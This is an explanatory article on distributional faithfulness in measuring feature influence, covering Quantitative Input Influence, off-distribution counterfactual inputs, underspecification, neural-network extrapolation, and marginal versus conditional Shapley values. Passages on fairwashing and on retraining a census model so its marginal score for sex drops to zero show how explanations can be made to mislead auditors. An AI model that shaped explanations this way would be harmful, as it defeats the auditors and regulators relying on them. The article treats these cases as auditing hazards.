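# Distributional faithfulness: measuring feature influence when counterfactual inputs fall outside the training distribution

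## Changing one input while holding the others fixed

Feature influence is the degree to which a machine-learning model's output responds to one of its inputs, by some stated measure. Lenders and regulators want such measures because the formula inside a modern model is usually too large to read, and they still need to know whether a loan was refused because of the applicant's income or her postcode. A common method is to change one input, leave the others as they were, and run the model again. But when inputs depend on one another, the edited combination may never have appeared in training, and is sometimes impossible in the real world.

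Distributional faithfulness is a requirement meant to address this problem. An influence measure is distributionally faithful if it depends only on how the model behaves on the distribution of interest, which consists of the inputs over which we average the influence. This can be a single input, one class of inputs or a whole dataset.

### The intervention as an experiment on a function

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features, which are measured properties such as age, income or the brightness of a pixel, and returns a number, such as a price or a probability of default. To train a model, a developer collects examples with known answers, picks a flexible family of functions, and has a computer search that family for the function with the lowest average error on those examples alone. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted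 Permutations*, write this as minimising an expected loss, where the loss penalises the gap between prediction and answer.

A single-input intervention sets one feature to a new value, leaves the others unchanged, and reruns the model. The edited input is called the counterfactual input. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.30. An analyst changes only the applicant's recorded income, raising it by $10,000, and the model's estimate falls to 0.22. The effect of that change for that applicant is −0.08.

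Changing one input while holding the others fixed is usually harder in the world than with a model. A doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. If she compares patients who took it with patients who did not, confounders, which are hidden common causes, may distort the comparison. For example, sicker patients may be more likely both to receive the drug and to die. A model f avoids this problem because we can rerun it on the same input with one feature changed. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data* that f "is in our computer", so anyone can answer a what-if question about it by computing. The reruns also have no noise to average away. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on causal claims about the insides of neural networks, treats the network as fully deterministic once the input and the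 intervention are fixed, so one rerun gives the exact effect for one input.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why the effect is causal. They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. In ordinary use the two are the same. When an analyst overrides an input, the true feature does not change, and whatever links income to postcode in the world cannot affect the overridden input. They write that "the only causal knowledge needed" is that the inputs cause the output.

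The conclusion is causal only about the model. A model may respond strongly to a feature that has no effect on anything in the world, and Mase and colleagues count being able to detect this as an advantage of studying f directly. The method also assigns no importance to features the model doesn't use, which is why *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends interventions for explaining a bank's credit model. Hooker and Mentch criticize the usual methods in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (2019), but they grant that change-one-feature methods take little computation, work with any kind of model, have no settings to tune, and are easy to explain to people in applied fields.

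Rerunning the model shows exactly what a given edit does, but explaining the output also requires someone to decide which edits to make and how to combine the results. Mase and colleagues compare the problem to an election in which a candidate was defeated by 10,000 votes and one issue lost her 11,000. It may be unfair to blame that issue alone, because nine others may have lost her as many votes.

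### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick built a general family of measures on the single-input intervention in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). They assumed complete control of a system's inputs, a full view of its outputs, and knowledge of the dataset it runs on. Their motivating case is a moving company that uses a classifier to help it hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they correlate with each other and with being hired. Correlations therefore cannot show which of the two the classifier uses. The difference matters legally because a company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

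In one illustration, a hiring classifier approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of women approved does not change. When she randomizes their lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. Lifting ability therefore influences whether this classifier hires women more than gender does.

The general definition starts from a quantity of interest Q, a number that summarises some aspect of the system's behaviour, such as the share of women hired or the decision about one person. The analyst computes Q on the real inputs. She then draws a new value for feature i from that feature's overall distribution, independently of everything else in the record, and computes Q again. The Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, of feature i is the difference:

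QII of i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with feature i redrawn)

The value is drawn independently on purpose, because this "breaks the correlations" between the feature and the other inputs. Otherwise, the effect of gender would stay mixed with the effect of strength. Elsewhere in the paper, Datta and colleagues say that transparency "requires us to destroy correlations".

They tested the idea on US census records, predicting income, and on a survey of young Americans, predicting arrests. They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, once with gender among the inputs and once without. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. The QII of gender fell from 0.036 to 0, which follows from the definition, since redrawing a value that the classifier doesn't use cannot change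 its output. The more informative result is that the correlation shifted by at most 0.013 in all eight comparisons, so an auditor who had only correlations could hardly have told which classifiers received gender.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss real influence. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns a positive result only for people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age or income alone has no effect. In their census data, more than half of the 19,537 people had no single feature that influenced their own outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore redraw sets of features together and divide the joint effect among the features using the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be revealed. Redrawing a set preserves the correlations within it but breaks those between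 the set and the other features.

### Inputs that could not exist

Breaking correlations means making up records. For the moving company this may do little harm, since a woman with the lifting strength of a typical male applicant is unusual but possible. With other pairs of features, the made-up records can be implausible or impossible. Hooker and Mentch consider a medical model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column across patients to measure its importance forces the model to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the same kind of shuffle can produce children who are retired. Mase and colleagues give other examples, including people who finished high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic.

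The census data in the QII experiments record schooling twice, once as a label and once as a number. Someone who left school in 11th grade has the number 7, and someone with only preschool has the number 1. Redrawing only the label can give a person a preschool education and the number 7, a combination that no census form would produce.

A model still returns an output for such records. Hooker and Mentch explain that if two features rise and fall together, no training example pairs a large value of one with a small value of the other, so predictions in that region mostly reflect how the learning method extrapolates beyond its data. An influence score that averages over edited inputs can give these predictions a lot of weight. The causal interpretation of the score still holds, because the model really would give that output for the pregnant man, but this doesn't establish that the output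 matters.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the model's training examples came from, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Real inputs often lie on or near a data manifold, a surface of lower dimension than the space of all conceivable inputs. Photographs are the standard example, because an image with every pixel set at random looks like static and almost never like a photograph. An off-distribution input is one that has zero or almost zero probability under the training distribution.

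The "almost" is needed because the boundary of a distribution's support is unclear. A pregnant man is outside the support of any sensible medical dataset, but a district of Boston with many large house lots and a high crime rate, another example from Mase and colleagues, is only very improbable. They note that algorithms exist for judging when a data point is out of distribution, but that there is no reliable way to say exactly where the support ends.

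### The two-copy example

The problem shows up in its purest form when one feature is an exact copy of another. Let t be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, let both features equal it, so that x1 = x2 = t, and let t also be the answer that the model should predict. Now take the family of models

f_k(x1, x2) = x1 + k(x1 − x2)

with one model for each value of k. On the data x1 − x2 is always zero, so the second term vanishes and f_k equals t. Every model in the family has zero error on every example that this distribution can produce, whatever k is, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

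Raising x1 by 0.1 while holding x2 fixed moves the input from (t, t) to (t + 0.1, t). The output becomes t + 0.1 + 0.1k, a change of 0.1(1 + k).

| k | Model | Output on the data | Change when x1 alone rises by 0.1 | Change when both rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | x2 | t | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | x1 | t | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2·x1 − x2 | t | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 10·x1 − 9·x2 | t | 1.0 | 0.1 |

However many models there are, they agree on all the data, but changing a single input can give any number, depending on k. When both features change together, the input stays on the data as long as t is no more than 0.9, and the models agree.

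The support here is the diagonal of the unit square, a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. Any change to x1 alone, however small, moves the input off the diagonal. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both ordinary values and only the pair (0.6, 0.5) never occurs. Janzing and colleagues used a similar example, with two binary features that always agree and the model f = x1. Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, although the two schooling columns in the census come close.

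### Where the term comes from, and what it does not mean

The term "distributional faithfulness" came two years after QII, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the QII paper. Leino and colleagues studied image classifiers to find the internal units that matter most to a network's decisions. As in the QII paper, they set out conditions that an influence measure should meet and derive the measure from them. They cite QII as a forerunner in this approach and state how theirs differs: "we carefully account for distributional faithfulness". They don't define the phrase separately, but one of their conditions expresses the idea. It requires influence to depend only on what the model does on the manifold that contains the input distribution, because a deep network's behavior elsewhere is "unpredictable".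 They also warn that Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a model's derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, may not meet this requirement, since the conditions it is based on don't enforce it.

In 2016 QII deliberately broke the correlations between inputs, but by 2018 researchers had come to see leaving the distribution as a hazard. The shift from tables to images probably explains some of this change. QII dealt with tables in which each column has a plain meaning, and Datta and colleagues left images for future work. We can picture a woman with a random lifting score and ask whether she should be hired, but it is much harder to say what a photograph shows after one region has been redrawn at random.

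The term is easily confused with "faithful" as most writing on explanation uses it, to describe how well an explanation fits the model it explains. Callison-Burch and colleagues (2024), surveying more than 110 explanation methods for language processing, require that a faithful explanation "accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use a similar definition based on the model's behaviour for a particular input, and show that existing tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the words that an explanation picks out and checks that the model's score falls; another keeps only those words and checks that the score does not fall. Both tests edit inputs, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the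 resulting off-distribution inputs can distort the results.

The two-copy example shows that a statement can meet one requirement but not the other. For k = 9, the statement "the output rises ten times as fast as x1" describes f_9 correctly, so it is faithful in the common sense. It is not distributionally faithful, because f_0 gives the same output as f_9 on every input in the data, but the corresponding statement for f_0 is "the output rises as fast as x1". A distributionally faithful measure must give both models the same score for x1, so it cannot show how their formulas differ.

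## What training settles and what it leaves open

The models f_k all fit the two-copy data equally well. Identical columns are an extreme case, but the reason for the tie applies to any model trained to minimise average error.

### Why the data cannot break the tie

In symbols, the expected loss that training tries to minimise is

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where x is an input from the training distribution, y is its correct answer, and ℓ is the loss on that one example. An input that the distribution never produces adds nothing to this average. Suppose that two functions f and g agree on the whole support. Then ℓ(f(x), y) equals ℓ(g(x), y) for every example that can occur, so L(f) = L(g). The same is true of the average over a training set of any size, and over a test set if the developer draws it from the same distribution. More examples pin down what the function should be on the support, but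 f and g stay tied.

Breaking the tie requires either examples from outside the support or an assumption about the function. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, worked out how strong that assumption must be when interventions push inputs beyond the training range. Assuming only that the function is continuous is not enough. For any predictor and any number c, some process generates the same training distribution but makes that predictor's worst-case error at least c above the best achievable. Exact extrapolation is possible if no two candidate functions agree on the support but differ elsewhere. Linear functions meet this condition when no feature is a fixed linear combination of the others, but they fail it in the two-copy example, where x1 and x2 are different linear functions with the same values on the diagonal.

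A limit on the steepness of the candidate functions partly settles their outputs outside the support. Suppose that no candidate has a slope above K, and that an edited input lies at distance δ from the nearest input in the support. Each function's output changes by at most Kδ between those two inputs, so two functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ at the edited input. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the square of this, 4K²δ², bounds the excess squared error when the interventions cut the influence of hidden common causes. In the two-copy example, a slope limit of 1 leaves only the models with k between −1 and 0, and raising x1 alone by 0.1 can then change the output by anything from 0 to 0.1. Small edits are safer than large ones under such a limit, but the limit only helps if K is small, and neural networks can be steep in directions in which the data do not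 vary.

### Adding a function that is zero on the data

Models with equal loss are easy to construct. If a function h is zero wherever data lie, then f + λh has the same loss as f for any model f and any number λ. In the two-copy example, h is x1 − x2 and λ is k.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, write this out for data on a flat surface of any dimension, using logistic regression as the model. The algebra is the same for other models. Suppose that inputs have D features but the data fill only a flat surface of dimension d. There are then D − d independent directions perpendicular to the surface. For each such direction n_i there is a constant b_i such that n_i·x = b_i for every input x in the data. Now define

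g(x) = f(x) + Σ λ_i (n_i·x − b_i)

Every bracket is zero on the data, so g and f agree there. But the derivative of g is the derivative of f plus Σ λ_i n_i. The λ_i can be any numbers, so the derivative of g can take any value in each of the D − d perpendicular directions without affecting the loss.

This explains the disagreement in the two-copy example. Raising x1 by 0.1 is the same as moving by (0.05, 0.05), along the diagonal, and then by (0.05, −0.05), perpendicular to it. Every f_k rises by 0.05 on the first movement and changes by 0.05 + 0.1k on the second, and the data do not constrain k.

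Data on a curved surface leave the same freedom. If all inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, the function x1² + x2² − 1 is zero on the circle, and adding λ times this function changes the model's outward slope by 2λ while leaving its outputs on the circle alone. Anders and colleagues prove a general theorem. Let S be a smooth, closed surface of dimension d, without self-crossings, inside a space of dimension D, and let f be any smooth function on S. Choose a smooth set of numbers v_{d+1}, …, v_D at each point of S. Then a smooth function F exists on the whole space that equals f on S and has, at each point x of S, the derivative

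∇F(x) = (∇_1 f(x), …, ∇_d f(x), v_{d+1}(x), …, v_D(x))

f determines the first d entries, which are the slopes along the surface. The remaining entries are the slopes perpendicular to it, and they can take any value.

The first step of the proof defines F near each point of S. One can choose coordinates there so that the surface is where the last D − d coordinates are zero, and let F be f plus the sum of each v_i times its coordinate x_i. The added terms vanish on the surface, and their slopes are the chosen v_i. The second step joins these local pieces into one function by averaging them with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. On the surface all the pieces equal f, so their average does too. Because the weights have a constant sum, their slopes add up to zero and do not disturb the chosen derivatives. Anders and colleagues suspect that the result is "entirely obvious to differential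 geometers".

Training doesn't fully determine how a model behaves off-distribution, so someone could deliberately build a model whose behaviour there makes its influence scores misleading. Models that developers train in good faith also have this gap, and some derivative-based measures address it by using only the slopes along the data surface.

For images, the directions that training leaves free can far outnumber those it settles. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 153 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 216 directions do. If we treat the 153 directions as the data surface for MNIST, the remaining 631 are perpendicular to it, and they contain about 80%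 of the squared length of a one-pixel change, averaged over all the pixels.

Real data vary a little in the remaining directions, but the theorem assumes they don't vary at all. In principle, even a small amount of variation determines which function training picks, but in practice it may have little effect. Suppose the second column is a copy of the first with errors of about 0.001, and the correct answer is x1. The mean squared error of f_k is then k² × 0.000001, so with unlimited data, training would pick k = 0. But the error of f_9 is only 0.000081, about a thousandth of the variance of the answer, and in a dataset of ordinary size, a little noise in the recorded answers could hide that difference.

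### What trained models do away from the data

The data do not determine k, but a learning procedure still returns one particular value. Suppose a developer fits w1·x1 + w2·x2 to the two-copy data by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, every step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so their difference stays at its starting value. Their sum ends at 1, as the data require. Weights that start at zero therefore end at (0.5, 0.5), which gives k = −0.5. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, shrinks the difference towards zero, whatever its starting value.

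Decision trees fill the gap in another way. A tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as x1 > 0.5, and returns the average training answer for the group in which an input lands. Its output is constant beyond the last threshold, and neither a tree nor an average of many trees can predict a value outside the range of the training answers. This rules out any function like f_9. It does not determine which column the tree will use, because a split on x1 divides the training examples exactly as the same split on x2 would. That choice depends on the software's tie-breaking rule or a random draw.

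| Fitted to the two-copy data | Result | Change when x1 alone rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, weights start at (0, 0) | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.05 |
| Linear model, weights start at (3, 0) | 2·x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| Deep tree that splits only on x1 | close to x1 | about 0.1 on average |
| Deep tree that splits only on x2 | close to x2 | 0 |

The training data do not determine a model's off-distribution behaviour, but that behaviour is still constrained and is not random. Much of it depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the penalties, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

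Melamed and colleagues prove a version of the starting-weights result for neural networks. They study networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They train only the first layer, on data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the part of each weight that is perpendicular to the data never moves from its random starting value. With the usual scale of starting weights, the perpendicular slope at any point on the data is, with high probability, at least

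√( (k/m) × (ℓ/d) / 2 )

where k/m is here the share of units active at that point and ℓ/d is the share of directions perpendicular to the data. If both shares are one half, the slope is at least 0.35, although nothing in the data called for any slope there. When the perpendicular directions far outnumber the hidden units, a small perpendicular step can be enough to flip the predicted class. Smaller starting weights or a sufficiently large L2 penalty make the networks less sensitive in these directions.

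Much further from the training data, ReLU networks follow a simpler pattern. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that their outputs soon become linear along any straight line leading away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width trained in infinitesimal steps, a setting that can be analysed mathematically. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs beyond the training range with an R² above 0.99. These networks therefore fail to extrapolate a quadratic or a cosine.

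These networks can continue a linear function correctly, but only if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when they held one feature constant in training or allowed some features only positive (or only negative) values. They link this to correlated features, as in an image collection where camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are then missing from the training data, and correct extrapolation is no longer guaranteed. It isn't guaranteed for the two-copy data either, because they cover a single direction.

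Later work qualifies this for networks with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that in very wide fully connected networks, one such layer anywhere keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The network without layer normalisation continued the trend it had reached at the edge of the data, while the outputs of the networks with it soon levelled off.

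Ziomek and colleagues also show that low training loss alone does not guarantee bounded outputs outside the training data. Even a network with layer normalisation can have weights that minimise the training loss but produce arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. The bound depends on how gradient descent reaches a solution, and it limits only the size of the outputs, so many different functions satisfy it.

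Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a different regularity in networks for images and text. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. They tested this on eight datasets, with changes ranging from added noise to sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a small model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The easier they were to distinguish, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

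Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs line up less well with a network's weights, so they produce weaker signals in its later layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which produce something close to the best constant answer. Xu and colleagues found straight lines rather than constants, but in a different setting. They follow simple inputs outward without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues corrupt or replace images and texts.

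Neither pattern gives much reassurance about single-input interventions. Kang and colleagues average over whole datasets that differ visibly from the training data, and a single-feature edit may be a much smaller change. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which contain small changes chosen to mislead a model, and they say they cannot yet predict exactly when the pattern will hold. Where it does hold, an edit that makes an image look unfamiliar may move the prediction towards the class frequencies for that reason alone, and an influence measure would wrongly attribute the whole movement to the edited feature.

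### Equally accurate models that behave differently

These results show that models could differ outside the training distribution. The best-known early evidence on whether models from ordinary training runs do differ came from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training procedure with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and compared the resulting models on new kinds of input. Google Research's summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, reports that behaviour in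 deployment can vary "even between training runs" after developers have dealt with known problems such as poorly chosen training data.

In a more recent experiment, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026, *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*) isolated a smaller part of the model. They froze encoders, which are large pretrained networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trained only a linear classifier on top, several times. The data, embeddings and training settings stayed the same, and only the classifier's random starting weights varied.

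They then tested how easily each classifier's decisions changed. For each example, they started at its embedding and moved step by step in the direction that raised the score of the second-choice class, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The success rate is the share of examples whose predicted class changed. The table gives the largest differences between retrained classifiers for some of the 23 combinations of dataset and encoder.

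| Dataset | Encoder | Range in accuracy (percentage points) | Range in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT + RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |

Retraining changed accuracy by no more than 3 points in 22 of the 23 combinations. It changed the success rate by 10 points or more in 22 of the 23, with a median of 22 points. Both exceptions were on the chest X-rays, where accuracy varied a good deal with DINOv2 and neither measure varied much with ViT. The success rate differed even more between encoders. On the digits, two encoders whose accuracy differed by 1 point had success rates 65 points apart.

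Gemou and colleagues attribute the variation to the position of each classifier's boundary. When they increased the penalty on the weights, the average distance from the examples to the boundary changed, and success rates fell as that distance grew, while accuracy hardly changed. Part of the effect may come from the search itself, since its steps are proportional to the classifier's weights and a classifier with small weights may run out of steps before reaching a boundary. When Gemou and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, though tight limits made it less stable.

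The experiment only approximates the two-copy problem. f_0 and f_9 agree on every real input, but two classifiers with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different examples. The search also edits embeddings, and a point in embedding space may not correspond to any possible photograph or review. The results still show that an auditor can learn little from a model's accuracy about how it will respond to nearby edits, even when only the initial weights of its last layer were changed.

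### The convex-hull objection

All of this assumes that ordinary new inputs differ meaningfully from off-distribution ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) give a reason to doubt this assumption in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. The convex hull of a set of points is the region containing every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a model interpolates on inputs inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates on inputs outside it.

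When inputs have many features, almost every new input falls outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found a similar pattern in real images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which they passed through a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with thirty only 1% did.

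They conclude that models in use extrapolate nearly all the time and often do it very well. If so, it seems odd to object to a counterfactual input because it lies outside the training data, since almost every photograph that a working classifier handles correctly also lies outside it.

An input can fall outside the hull and still be typical, because the hull depends on which examples someone happened to collect, while the support depends only on the distribution that produced them. In the theorem, the new point is drawn from the same distribution over the ball as the earlier ones, and it falls outside the hull only because the sample is small for such a large space. An input can also fall inside the hull and be improbable or even impossible. If the data lie on a circle, the centre is inside the hull but can never occur. The average of two photographs is inside the hull of any collection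 that contains both, but it looks like a double exposure.

Distance from the training data is a more useful guide than membership of its convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull, but not very far. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of small classifiers for digits and photographs. Compressing the layer's 128 units to four or eight numbers preserved the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images were inside the hull. Even there, closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. Balestriero and colleagues call for definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that match how well models perform.

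The two kinds of input also differ in whether a developer can measure the model's accuracy on them. She can collect new labeled photographs, nearly all of them outside the hull, and count how many the model gets right. This doesn't work for the pair (0.6, 0.5) in the two-copy example, because the distribution will never produce it, and for a pregnant man there may be no correct answer to compare with the model's output.

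## Deciding whether to explain the model's function or its behaviour on real inputs

A medical model's output for a pregnant man is a fact about the model's formula, even if it affects no patient. Anyone who measures feature influence has to decide whether such facts should count. Researchers have debated this mainly in connection with the Shapley value, because computing it requires deciding what a model would predict from only some of its inputs.

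### Two ways to score a set of known features

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a group S would earn on its own. Suppose that the n members join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the amount by which the earnings rise when she joins. This amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

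φ_i = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without member i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is the only way to divide the whole team's earnings that meets three conditions. Members who always contribute the same amount get equal credit (symmetry), a member who never adds anything gets none (dummy), and credits from two separate games add up (additivity).

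For a model, the features take the place of the members, and the output for one input takes the place of the earnings. The difficulty is v(S), because a model cannot run on half a record. Marginal scoring keeps the known features at their values in the input x, draws the missing ones from their overall distribution, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional scoring draws the missing features only from inputs that share the known values:

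v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose we know only that a patient is pregnant. Marginal scoring draws the patient's sex from the whole dataset, so about half of the records it gives the model may describe pregnant men. Conditional scoring draws only women. Many papers call marginal scoring interventional or off-manifold, and conditional scoring observational or on-manifold. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two kinds of scoring agree only when the features are independent.

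Marginal scoring comes in two versions. QII draws each missing feature separately, while KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software, takes all the missing values from one real record. This preserves the links among the missing features but breaks their links with the known ones. SHAP's designers defined its scores by the conditional rule but computed them by the marginal rule, on the assumption that features are independent. Other researchers tried to approximate the conditional scores more closely. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop these efforts, arguing that the marginal scores the software computed were correct and the conditional definition was wrong.

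### The two-copy example under both rules

Take the two-copy models f_k = x1 + k(x1 − x2) and an input (t, t). The average output is 1/2, so the two credits must add up to t − 1/2. Under marginal scoring, knowing only x1 gives (1 + k)t − k/2, because x2 is 1/2 on average. Knowing only x2 gives (1 + k)/2 − kt. Under conditional scoring, knowing either feature reveals the other, so both scores are t. For t = 0.9 and k = 3 the results are:

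| | Marginal scoring | Conditional scoring |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x1 known | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| v with x2 known | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| v with both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value of x2 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

In general, marginal scoring gives x1 a credit of (1 + k)(t − 1/2) and x2 a credit of −k(t − 1/2). Each credit is the feature's coefficient in the formula multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Conditional scoring gives each feature a credit of (t − 1/2)/2, whatever k is.

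Every output on the data lies between 0 and 1, but the marginal scores include outputs such as f_3(0.9, 0.1) = 3.3 in their averages. Conditional scoring never uses such outputs and is distributionally faithful, but it gives x2 half the credit even when k = 0 and the formula does not contain x2. People disagree about which of these results is the mistake.

### Credit for features the model never uses

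Janzing and colleagues object to giving x2 credit. In their binary version of the example, where the model outputs x1, conditional scoring gives each feature 0.25 when both are 1. This does not violate the dummy condition, which applies to v rather than f. Learning x2 changes the expected output because it reveals x1, so x2 contributes to v. The Shapley value's guarantees therefore do not establish whether the model uses a feature unless v is chosen so that they do.

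One argument for marginal scoring is that observing a feature's value differs from setting it. Observing x1 also gives us information about x2, so the change in expected output reflects both features, whereas setting x1 isolates its effect on the output.

They also tested both rules on linear models, including some fitted to smartphone motion data. They defined a feature's correct credit as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, and marginal scoring came much closer to this. That result was almost certain, because for a linear model this product is the marginal Shapley value. The experiment shows how far apart the rules can be, but not which one gives the better explanation.

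In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression. They fitted the model to ten features from 442 patients, and only three features had non-zero coefficients: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional scoring still assigned credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it depends on a feature that has no effect on its output.

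Conditional credit can also move in the wrong direction. In one example, the model is 100x + y and the data contain three equally likely points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional credit for y falls from about 16 at (1, 0) to about −8 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the much larger 100x term is present.

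Analysts face another difficulty when they estimate conditional scores directly from a dataset. If no one else in the data shares a person's income, age or blood pressure, any one of these values identifies that person's record. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same amount. Analysts can treat nearby values as equal, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the credit each feature gets depends on how close values must be to count as equal, and they had no principled way to choose that threshold.

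Baseline Shapley replaces the values of missing features with those from one chosen reference input. It never credits a feature the model doesn't use, and the analyst can choose a reference that suits the purpose. To explain a refused loan, for example, she can give the reference the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. But mixing an applicant's values with those of a reference input can also produce impossible records.

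### Credit that depends on unreal inputs

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the main case for conditional scoring. They point out that two models with the same outputs on the data always get the same conditional scores, while their marginal scores can differ as widely as their formulas do. They also show that if the other columns determine a sensitive feature such as sex, a developer can replace the sex column in the formula with a calculation from those columns. The model's decisions stay the same, but the marginal score for sex drops to zero.

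Frye and colleagues tested this on US census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the recorded sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores. The zero correctly describes how the second network uses the sex column, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the further training changed how the network treats women.

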